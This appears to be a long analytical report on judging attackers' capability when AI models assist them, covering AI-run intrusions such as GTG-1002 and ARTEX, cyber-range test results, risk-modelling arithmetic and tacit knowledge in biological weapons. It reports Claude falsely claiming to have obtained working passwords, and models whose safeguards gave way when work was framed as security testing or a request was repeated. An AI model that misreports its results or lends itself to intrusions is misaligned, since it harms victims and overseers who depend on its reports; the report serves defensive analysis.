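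People still seem to decide which organisations to attack. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) summarises a public notice of 5 December in which the bureau described people picking the targets and supervising the agents. A list of victims can therefore still show what an attacker wants. It is weaker evidence of what the attacker knows, and may become weaker still, because Guru and colleagues already list autonomous target selection among the behaviours analysts need to start recording.

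### What happens to the stolen data

How an attacker uses stolen data is probably the best remaining sign of experience, at least in crimes committed for money. Turning data into money depends on people outside the victim's network, including buyers who have reason to distrust strangers.

The attacker on the South Korean firms stole personal information about roughly 67,000 people, by the FBI's count, and then asked Claude for help finding Korean Telegram groups that trade in such data. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) relays a BleepingComputer report that the recovered records showed no specific plan for making money. CrowdStrike still judged, with moderate confidence, that the motive was financial. These findings are compatible if the attacker wanted money but broke into the banks before planning how to make it.

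Other ARTEX users had planned further ahead and had a use for the data before they took it. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) describes an Amazon study of groups that stole credentials for AI services and used them to run the models that searched for more credentials.

A model can sort stolen files, estimate what they are worth and suggest where to sell them, but it can't give a newcomer a reputation among criminal buyers. Evidence of what happened to the data arrives late. An analyst may not learn it until months after the theft, and may never learn it in espionage cases, where the customer just reads the documents.

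### Operational security

Models can advise people on how to secure a server or hide their location, but people still have to think to ask, and AI tools create new records that they can overlook. The attacker who targeted the South Korean firms left session histories and the agent's memory files in open directories. One prompt contained a Telegram username and a location in Guangdong province, which CrowdStrike considered likely to be the attacker's own. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* that the company said the attacker might be a 26-year-old in Guangdong but could not confirm it.

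Carelessness doesn't show that an operator is an amateur. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) describes an espionage campaign against government systems in Thailand, Afghanistan and Taiwan. The campaign's operators had left logs and victims' source code on 13 servers.

Consistent care over many months is better evidence, because the same people must follow tedious rules every day, even when breaking them would let an agent finish sooner. The amount of traffic inside the victim's network is a related clue. The FBI warns that ARTEX generates large amounts of traffic that may set off alarms, and relies on speed to finish before defenders can react. An operator who makes such a framework work slowly and quietly gives up its main advantage to stay hidden, which suggests some understanding of how defenders work.

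### GTG-1002

The best-known AI-assisted operation suggests that skill may now lie instead in how attackers arrange their models. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign that it called GTG-1002 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in for about four to six important decisions in each campaign.

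The attackers ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with hacking tools. They connected open-source testing tools to Claude Code so that Claude could run them and act on the results. Claude then scouted networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data.

In Anthropic's study, the maximum risk score went to a group that used only 30 techniques across 13 of ATT&CK's 14 tactics, a profile comparable to those of dozens of medium-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues concluded that the group stood out for its orchestration, meaning how it arranged the model and tools to carry out one stage after another with little human direction.

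That is plausible, but one case can't establish it. The risk score also includes impact, and the group had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. The group would have scored highly even if people had typed every command.

Using an agent did not by itself distinguish the group. Guru and colleagues found that 80% of the accounts in their study had misused Claude Code, and that people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only the coding agent had statistically indistinguishable risk profiles. If orchestration mattered, it was because of what the operators built around the agent.

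### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security researchers doubted the original disclosure. Kevin Beaumont said that the attackers weren't inventing anything new and complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders use to look for the same intruder. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group didn't believe that attackers could get models to perform so well when nobody else could.

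Anthropic had already acknowledged that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic also corrected its claim about speed, from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second. The June 2026 study by Guru and colleagues named some of the group's techniques and said that Anthropic shares technical indicators with partners in government and industry. That may help those partners, but it doesn't let outside researchers check Anthropic's account.

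Tentler's doubt about what models could do looks much weaker after a year in which other companies documented agents running large parts of real intrusions. Beaumont's remark about familiar methods fits Anthropic's own conclusion, since Guru and colleagues also found nothing exceptional in the list of techniques. The complaint about missing evidence still stands. Nobody outside the company can verify the 80–90% figure, so an analyst should treat it as the provider's estimate.

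The need to check Claude's work may be the most useful detail in the account for judging the operators' own skill. People who could recognise a false claim of success, and who built their own framework before such frameworks were common, probably knew a good deal about both intrusions and software.

### What ATT&CK leaves out

ATT&CK has no obvious place to record orchestration. Guru and colleagues matched all their observations to existing entries, but found no entry for an agent that runs a whole sequence of stages, changes direction in the middle of an attack or acts without human intervention. ATT&CK has had an entry for obtaining AI tools since 2024, but that entry doesn't cover a model then conducting the intrusion.

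Two very different intruders could have identical ATT&CK records. Suppose each scans a network, logs in with a stolen password, installs a backdoor and copies a database. One is a team of five that takes three weeks, and the other is a single person who types a goal into ARTEX and has the database within hours.

The FBI's alert on ARTEX shows the same problem in practice. The bureau matched ARTEX activity to dozens of ordinary entries, such as active scanning and the use of valid accounts. There were no entries for the automation or the speed, so the bureau had to describe them in the surrounding text.

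Guru and colleagues propose new categories that cut across the existing ones. These categories describe how an attacker links techniques together and who or what makes the decisions. In June 2026, they said Anthropic was discussing changes with MITRE.

The proposal addresses a real gap, but the new categories would often be hard to fill in. Defenders see commands arriving on their machines but usually can't tell whether a person or an agent chose them. Speed alone isn't enough to show which, since ordinary scripts are also fast and can run many tasks at once. A quick change that depends on the last result, like the adjusted waiting time at the internet provider, is a better clue. Even then, an analyst can't easily tell whether somebody was watching and approving each step.

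Until the catalogue changes, analysts can add their own field for each stage to record whether a person chose the steps, an agent chose them, or this is unknown. They should note the evidence beside each entry. Many intrusions will have to be marked "unknown", but that is better than letting readers assume that a long list of techniques means a large team.

### When anyone can download the orchestration

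GTG-1002's operators had to build their own arrangement of models and tools, but this soon became unnecessary. Team Cymru dates the first public code of the CyberStrikeAI platform to 8 November 2025, within days of Anthropic's disclosure, and found 21 internet addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026. The Chinese security company ThreatBook bought CyberStrikeAI in September and withdrew the open-source version in November because of abuse. By then, according to The Hacker News, users had copied the project more than 1,300 times, and some independent copies remained available.

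ARTEX spread faster. Its developer released it in July 2026 according to the FBI, or in August according to Greig. A user states a goal in ordinary language, and specialised agents turn it into commands and run them. ARTEX has no model of its own, so the user connects one. Attackers mostly chose cheap Chinese models from DeepSeek, which showed no observable safeguards when users presented the work as security testing.

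CrowdStrike published its research on the South Korean attacks on 7 October, and the developer took the code down the next day. The removal had little visible effect. ThreatRoundup cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet at some point between June and late November, and about 90% of them (7,596) first appeared after the takedown. This isn't a count of attackers, because some panels belong to researchers and professional testers, and those behind firewalls are missing.

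The people who attack with ARTEX have little in common. The bank intruder appears to have been a person with no clear plan for the loot. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes an espionage group using the same framework against multiple high-value targets. Greig reports that Microsoft connected ARTEX with Chinese state-backed actors in an attack on the software company ConnectWise that, by the FBI's count, gave access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. According to Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026), Google has observed a similar mix of state-linked and criminal groups adopting frameworks of this kind.

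Finding ARTEX in a network therefore does very little to distinguish a state agency from a lone thief. The FBI says that people with minimal technical expertise can use it for complex operations against several targets at once. Orchestration was reasonable evidence of skill in November 2025, when few people had it, but a year later it was mostly evidence that someone had downloaded a tool.

Custom orchestration may not be a good sign of an operator's skill, even though somebody had to write it. The FortiGate attacker couldn't debug an exploit but had ARXON working within weeks. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports an August 2026 case in which eight AI models assembled an autonomous hacking tool. Guru and colleagues propose orchestration as the dividing line between low and high risk, though they also warn of low-skilled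 actors who can build and operate expert-level systems. That line worked when orchestration was rare, but it will separate attackers less well as more of them have it.

Orchestration still belongs in the assessment, as part of AI-assisted capability, because it affects how much time a defender has. In the intrusion at the internet provider, the attacker first queried subscriber records seven minutes after the first recorded command, and had put backdoors on three more servers by the thirteenth minute. Decipher notes that these times exclude any earlier preparation, which may have included human work that nobody saw.

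Defences can still stop a framework that works at this speed. The FBI records several attempts to reach the servers that control a Windows network with ARTEX, and endpoint protection blocked them all. How the operator responds to a block is better evidence of their skill than the attack itself. An operator who only knows how to start ARTEX will probably start it again somewhere else, while one who returns a week later by a route the framework doesn't offer has either shown some skill of their own or found a better model.

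## Estimating what an actor can do with a given model in a cyberattack

The analyst has to estimate both the operator's own skill and what the model adds. Estimates of the model's contribution usually start from its test results, which show what it did under conditions the testers chose. To apply these results to a real actor, the analyst has to work out whether the actor can get that model, whether safeguards would get in the way, what people would still have to do, and how much the target's defences would stop.

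### What the model did in the test

On 1 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the strongest result so far. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model has to break into by itself. The range, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI worked on it for five months with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. In its earlier ranges, AISI had planted a weak route for models to find, but it planted none in this one.

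| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI said that both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". The models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before.

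Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that a model always succeeds. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time (0.78¹²). The twelve runs were also all on the same network. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, reports that the model left 140 of 226 challenges on real systems unsolved, though the 86 it solved were far more than GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.

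The test differed from a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Zero Energy had automated security controls, but nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they started roughly where an attacker with a foothold would, though without any passwords. Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and the network was smaller than most companies', which meant less to search but also fewer ways in.

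AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability, but a real attacker's chance of success could be much lower than the test result, because the attacker may face safeguards and defenders that were absent from the test.

The result implies that lack of skill would no longer be much of an obstacle for an actor who has an Astra model without safeguards and already has a foothold in a network like this one. The models needed only a goal, and $168 is well within the $1,000 budget of RAND's lowest tier. The FortiGate attacker, who usually gave up on patched systems, could have left such a model to look for another way in. The result does not show how an unskilled actor would get the foothold. AISI plans to test that step separately in the next version of the range.

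### Whether the actor can get the model

Anyone can pay to use GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards on. OpenAI offers a more permissive version only to security users it has approved. Criminals can also get models elsewhere. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying that attackers combine hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to commercial models. Resold access can hide the buyer from the provider, but it doesn't remove the model's trained refusals.

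Open-weight models are the easiest to get. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them with closed models. On short tasks that each need one skill, the best open model, GLM-5.2 from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On whole simulated networks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

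For an intrusion, seven months is the more relevant figure, though AISI considers it weaker evidence because it comes from only a few ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, should appear between mid-March and mid-June 2027, though it may take longer. AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that closed models have made since April. A comparison by the consulting firm Booz Allen, reported in The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, gives some reason for doubt. The open models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 scored 38 and 37, about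 level with Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model, which scored 36. Claude Mythos, the closed model that made the jump, scored 80.

A delay of a few months can change the conclusion of an assessment with a deadline, though it probably matters little for policy over several years. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, is among those who think the delay hardly matters. He takes a June warning from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, to mean that governments no longer expect to keep these abilities away from malicious actors.

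For example, the earlier question about five extortionists and a hospital allows only open-weight models released by 1 December 2026, so the analyst should start from GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3. If it had allowed any open-weight model released before its deadline of 30 June 2027, the analyst would have had to consider a model as capable as Astra.

### What safeguards remain

Safeguards on an open-weight model do little to hinder an actor. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

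Hosted models are harder to misuse. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten times with Astra would still get at least one answer 59% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can reuse a wording that works and each failure gives the provider another chance to notice. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers risky.

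The refusal rate is therefore a poor measure of how likely this actor is to get enough help to finish the operation before losing the account, which is what the analyst needs to know. Nobody has published a good estimate of that likelihood. In RAND's randomised trial, half of the participants with AI met refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. The refusals slowed participants down, but they had no reason to fear a ban because the study was authorised.

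### What the actor has to add

The same trial is the best evidence on how much novices can do with a model's help. RAND gave AI tools to half of the participants and asked everyone to carry out three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

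AI may have made a difference even though the gains were generally not statistically significant. Suppose 38% of 40 novices with AI finished, compared with 20% of 40 novices without it. The usual 95% confidence interval for the gain would run from −1.5 to 37.5 percentage points, which is compatible with both no benefit and a very large one.

AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. RAND thinks AI gave them some basic skills, or the motivation to keep going. If this holds outside the laboratory, AI may increase the number of people who attempt attacks more than it increases each person's chance of finishing one.

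The trial probably underestimates what a novice can do now, because a novice can now download a better model than the participants had. That model, GLM-5.2, matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's ranges, and Opus 4.5 is newer than all the models RAND names, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

Actors also have to supply the scaffolding. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th of 18 models in Booz Allen's comparison, with a score of 13. Booz Allen then paired it with attack software, and The Next Web reports that this cheap addition changed the ranking.

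### What the defences stop

Zero Energy had no active defenders, so it measured something closer to gross than to net capability. It gives no evidence on whether a model could avoid detection or keep its access while people tried to remove it.

An analyst can use the running times to judge whether defenders could interrupt an intrusion. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, longer than one night, so a hospital whose staff check the network every morning would have a chance to interrupt an intrusion of that length. If they checked only on weekdays, the intrusion could finish over a weekend. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, short enough to finish in a single night.

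Ordinary precautions also stop many current attacks. The NCSC said in November that AI-assisted attackers were not exploiting any new kinds of weakness.

### One weak step limits the chain

An analyst can combine all this by dividing the attack into steps and estimating each one. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the risk-modelling paper from December 2025, takes its steps from ATT&CK's 14 tactics and leaves out any whose failure would not stop the attack. It then multiplies the probabilities:

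P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × P(step 3 | step 2) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". P(step 2 | step 1) is the chance that the second step succeeds if the first one has.

For the five extortionists and the hospital, four steps are enough. All the figures are invented:

| Step | No model | Open-weight model | GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get into the network from outside | 20% | 20% | 20% |
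| Gain administrator control | 25% | 50% | 95% |
| Find the patient records and backups | 50% | 70% | 95% |
| Encrypt them before anyone intervenes | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| **Whole attack** | **1.5%** | **5.3%** | **16%** |

Astra makes the group about eleven times as likely to succeed, but the group still fails five times out of six. Most of those failures happen at the first step, getting in, because this example assumes that a model doesn't help with it. A model that always completed the other three steps would raise the overall chance of success to only 20%, while doubling the chance of getting in would raise it to 32%. This is why RAND recommends that researchers measure uplift on the bottleneck tasks.

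The 20% limit applies to a single attempt at entry. If the group could make five independent attempts within its 30 days, its chance of getting in would be 67% and its chance of completing the attack with Astra would be 55%. A model that reduces the time and effort each attempt takes can therefore ease a bottleneck, even if each attempt is no more likely to succeed.

Defenders can use the same table. If the hospital hired a night-time monitoring service that cut the last step from 90% to 30%, the Astra figure would fall to about 5%.

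When an attacker can try several methods at one step, the paper combines them with a different rule:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

If a stolen password works 10% of the time and an unpatched remote-access server gives access 11% of the time, the chance that at least one works is 10% + 11% − 1.1%, or about 20%. This assumes the two are independent.

Estimating the probability of each step given success at the previous one reduces a common error, which is to multiply average success rates as if the steps were independent. For example, suppose half of all hospitals are lax and half are strict, and an attacker has a 90% chance at each of two steps in a lax hospital but only 10% in a strict one. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying gives a 25% chance of completing both. The true figure is 41%, because an attacker who gets through the first step is probably in a lax hospital.

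### From one attack to a year of attacks

The paper's full method estimates how much damage a whole class of attackers does in a year:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In another invented case, 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and cause $500,000 of damage per success. The expected annual loss is $20 million. If AI raises the number of gangs to 130, the attempts to 30 and the success rate to 3%, the loss becomes $58.5 million. No factor grew by more than 50%, but the total almost tripled. Someone assessing a single group can leave out the number of attackers, whereas a company deciding whether to release a model needs all four factors.

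The researchers built nine of these models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. They began with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help, using incident data mostly from before attackers widely used AI. They then tied the factors to two public tests of hacking ability, Cybench and BountyBench. Cybench has 40 security exercises, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws.

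Experts looked at a task from one of these tests and estimated, for example, how likely attackers would be to gain administrator control if they had a model that could solve that task and all easier ones. When a new model comes out, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and look up the matching estimates without asking the experts again.

The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their answers in a workshop and estimated again, as is standard in a Delphi study. The experts covered only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies, because even that took about 50 sets of estimates each. For the other eight, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five different experts.

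A program then drew random values from one expert's ranges, multiplied them, and repeated this many times across all the experts. This produced a spread of possible losses, which shows how uncertain the estimate is.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 increased the expected loss. In the other two, espionage by top state agencies and ransomware attacks on large companies, it appeared to reduce the loss. The simulated experts did expect AI tools to mislead some attackers, but part of the reduction came from the method. For quantities such as the damage from an attack, the program calculates an average from the lowest value, the best guess and the highest value:

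average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

An estimate with a lowest value of 1, a best guess of 2 and a highest value of 21 has an average of 5. If a simulated expert keeps the best guess but narrows the range to 1–3, the average falls to 2 and the expected loss drops by 60%. The simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than the baseline had.

### How far to trust the experts

Human experts expected AI to raise losses from ransomware far more than experts simulated by a language model did, in some cases by more than ten times as much. The two groups' probabilities for the steps of an attack differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. An analyst can therefore trust the step probabilities somewhat more than the yearly totals, although the two groups could agree and both be wrong.

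Some of the human experts' answers were odd. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult. Experts whose answers were far from the group's average were often almost as certain as the others.

Neither test measures the ability to deceive people, so the estimates for tricking an employee into giving up a password are extrapolated from technical exercises. The tests also provide little evidence about getting in, which was the weakest step in the hospital example.

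Uncertainty about each step compounds across the attack. If the open-weight figures in the table could be anywhere from 10% to 40%, 30% to 70%, 50% to 85% and 60% to 90%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds could be anywhere from 0.9% to 21%. All four figures are unlikely to be at their lowest at once if the errors are independent. But the errors may not be independent, because an analyst who overrates the model will probably do so at every step where it helps.

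The researchers rightly advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Such a model is more useful for finding the step on which two analysts disagree. If one estimates 5% and the other 20%, the table may show that they differ only on how easily the group can get in, and they can then investigate that.

### Bayesian networks and risk thresholds

Most thresholds in AI companies' safety policies describe what a model can do. OpenAI, for example, rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. AISI said the Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's decision to give both Astra models that rating. But the rating doesn't measure how likely an attack is or how much harm it would do.

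*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes that risk thresholds be quantitative and that companies use Bayesian networks to estimate how close an AI model is to one. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts with arrows from each fact to those it affects. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. Some of these probabilities can come from tests of the AI model and others from reports of real attacks. The paper's case study is phishing, where AI makes messages more convincing and lets attackers send more of them, but also helps defenders.

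A network with two facts is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70% chance that the extortionists are running a strong model without safeguards. With such a model they would have a 60% chance of producing a working new exploit, and without one 10%:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45

The group therefore has a 45% chance of producing the exploit. If police find the model on the group's server, the chance rises to 60%. Analysts can also use the network to infer causes from effects. If investigators find a working new exploit first, the probability that the group has the model rises from 70% to 93% (0.42 ÷ 0.45).

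The December 2025 models are also Bayesian networks, but they were built with a simpler structure that can't be used to infer the chance of success at one step from success at another. They are adequate for forecasting losses but less useful to an investigator who learns the facts of a case in no particular order.

With a larger network, a company could decide to add safeguards once a model raised the yearly chance of a successful attack on some hospital by more than five percentage points. The estimate would rise if more criminals started using such models and fall if hospitals improved their defences.

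There is a good argument for keeping the simpler rules, which consider only a model's capability. A company can test what a model does before releasing it but can only guess how many criminals will use it, and a company that wants to release the model can choose convenient guesses. Jackson and colleagues reply, in effect, that the simpler rules rest on the same guesses without stating them. Both points seem right. A capability test is safer for deciding whether to add protection, while a network is more useful for deciding how much to add and for showing outsiders which assumptions the decision depends on.

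### How quickly the estimates date

AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the two Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. Short tests have become outdated just as fast. No model could complete AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, and a year later Claude Mythos Preview completed 73% of them.

The December 2025 method's estimates remain usable as models improve, but only until a model solves the hardest task in the test. After that, the method gives every better model the same estimate.

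The price of finding a flaw can also fall quickly. The security company Xint tested whether widely available models could find one serious flaw in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. In Xint's *The falling cost of a hack*, no model could find it in May 2026, but one found it for $43 in July and one for $4 in September. Xint sells AI security testing and chose the flaw itself, so the price of finding other flaws may not have fallen as fast.

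Descriptions of what attackers are doing can also go out of date within weeks. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that nobody had yet seen a rise in attacks to match the record rate at which companies were fixing their software. Two months later, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

Broader judgments have lasted longer. In an earlier forecast quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the NCSC expected AI to increase the volume and impact of intrusions up to 2027 by improving existing techniques "rather than creating novel threat vectors". The attacks the NCSC described in November fit that forecast, but the original research the Astra models did in Zero Energy suggests it may not hold through 2027.

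An analyst should therefore date the estimate for each step in the chain separately. The hospital's backups and the group's money may not change for months, but the analyst should recheck the open-weight column whenever someone releases a better open model. If one as capable as Astra appears, the group's chance of success rises from about 5% to 16%, even if none of its five members has learned anything new.

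## Estimating biological and chemical weapons capability

Analysts estimating biological or chemical weapons capability have few incidents to study, and nobody can lawfully run the full test. For cyberattacks, by contrast, they can study years of incidents and let a model attack a copy of a hospital's network overnight. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, counts only two known non-state efforts to make and spread an airborne biological weapon or anthrax: one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters sent to American journalists and politicians in 2001. Researchers therefore use harmless substitutes or written questions, and have to judge how well the results apply to real weapons.

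Making a biological or chemical weapon also requires materials, equipment and a place to work, whereas software costs nothing to copy. Every purchase gives someone a chance to notice. Feedback is slower too. The AI agent that broke into the internet provider could change a setting and quickly see whether it had worked, while someone growing cells may wait days to discover a mistake and still not know which step caused it. Agents helped unskilled hackers partly by retrying until something worked, which is much less useful when each attempt takes a week.

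### Know-how that nobody wrote down

The main reason to doubt that a beginner could make a weapon using documents, or a model trained on them, is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and find hard to write down.

The sociologist Harry Collins gave the classic example of tacit knowledge in the 1970s, after studying laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Published articles described the laser, but he found no laboratory that had built a working one from written sources alone. The successful laboratories had been in contact with people who already had one. Collins later distinguished several reasons why knowledge stays tacit. Some is unwritten only because nobody thought to mention it or wanted to share it. Some is bodily skill, like riding a bicycle, and some comes only from belonging to a community that practises the craft.

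Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley applied this argument to weapons in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), drawing on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. Even state programmes with large staffs and budgets struggled to move work between sites using written instructions alone. Secrecy made this worse, because scientists who weren't allowed to talk to each other couldn't learn from each other's failures. If Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is right, an analyst can learn more from whom a group's members have worked with than from which papers they have downloaded.

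### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, so it is the usual test case for this argument. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the cult set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990 and soon sprayed a toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament. Nobody noticed, because the crudely produced toxin was harmless. In 1993 the cult released bacteria over a neighbourhood. Some pets and birds died and residents complained of a smell, but no people were hurt. Bleek concludes that repeated failures did not dissuade the cult.

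Aum Shinrikyo's chemical weapons did work. On 20 March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground. According to Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, the attack killed 13 people and injured more than 5,500.

Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a long study of Aum Shinrikyo's biological and chemical weapons programmes, published as *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011). According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons risks, the research included interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig as explaining that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", while a suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe. The study suggested that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than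 biological ones.

Aum shows that money and trained staff don't guarantee a working biological weapon. It is weaker evidence that the cult failed for lack of tacit knowledge. Later genetic analysis matched the bacteria from 1993 to a harmless strain used in vaccines, so even an expert could not have hurt anyone with them. The cult's failures also happened under the same leaders and with much the same staff, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

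The 2001 anthrax letters fit the argument better. They killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist with long experience of anthrax, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove this. Experience seems to have mattered more than money both in this case and in Aum's. But Aum's failure is weak evidence that similar groups would fail, because one failure would be unsurprising even if half of them would succeed.

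### What a model might supply

Critics of the tacit-knowledge argument reply that much of this know-how is merely unwritten, or scattered across places where few people would look. When something goes wrong, a model trained on millions of papers, manuals and forum posts may be able to look at a photo and suggest what happened, as an experienced colleague would.

Tests of this ability give the reply some support. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by virologists, about practical problems in the laboratory. Experts averaged 22.1% on its hardest format. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of 48.3% in February, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports 59% in July. (A system card is the document in which a developer describes a model and its safety tests.)

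These scores show that a model can answer questions that once required a specialist, but not that a beginner would know what to ask or could put the answer into practice. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally considered tacit knowledge important, though some thought people overstate it as a barrier. Two trials published in February 2026 tested what beginners can do with a model's help.

### Novices at a desk

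*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models and the internet with novices who had only the internet. The researchers came from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley. The 57 participants worked on eight sets of written or programming tasks relevant to biosecurity and had up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, which was added partway through.

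The study reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, but the range it gives for this figure, 2.63 to 6.87, is for a ratio of odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. That is a large gain, but the novices with models still got more than four-fifths of the work wrong.

On the virology test, novices with models scored 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for novices without them and 22.2% for experts. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores. But the experts worked without models and had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't mean that a novice with a model knows more than a virologist.

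The models often did better alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% alone, while novices using models scored 25.3%. Participants missed some of the help the models could have given because they didn't ask the right question or didn't accept a correct reply.

The novices gained nothing on one long virology task, where those with models scored 53.4% and those without scored 58.2%. Both groups had received the key scientific paper, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this meant participants had to read rather than search for information. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks came from finding the right source. The virology task also had problems, including a missing section in the instructions and some refusals by the models.

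With 57 participants, the trial looks broader than it is. Ten people without a scientific background did all the multiple-choice and short-answer tests, while the other 47, who could program, typically did one longer task each. Some participants had experience testing language models, which most beginners lack.

### Novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested beginners in a real laboratory (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They received safety training and a short course on using models, but nobody taught them the laboratory work.

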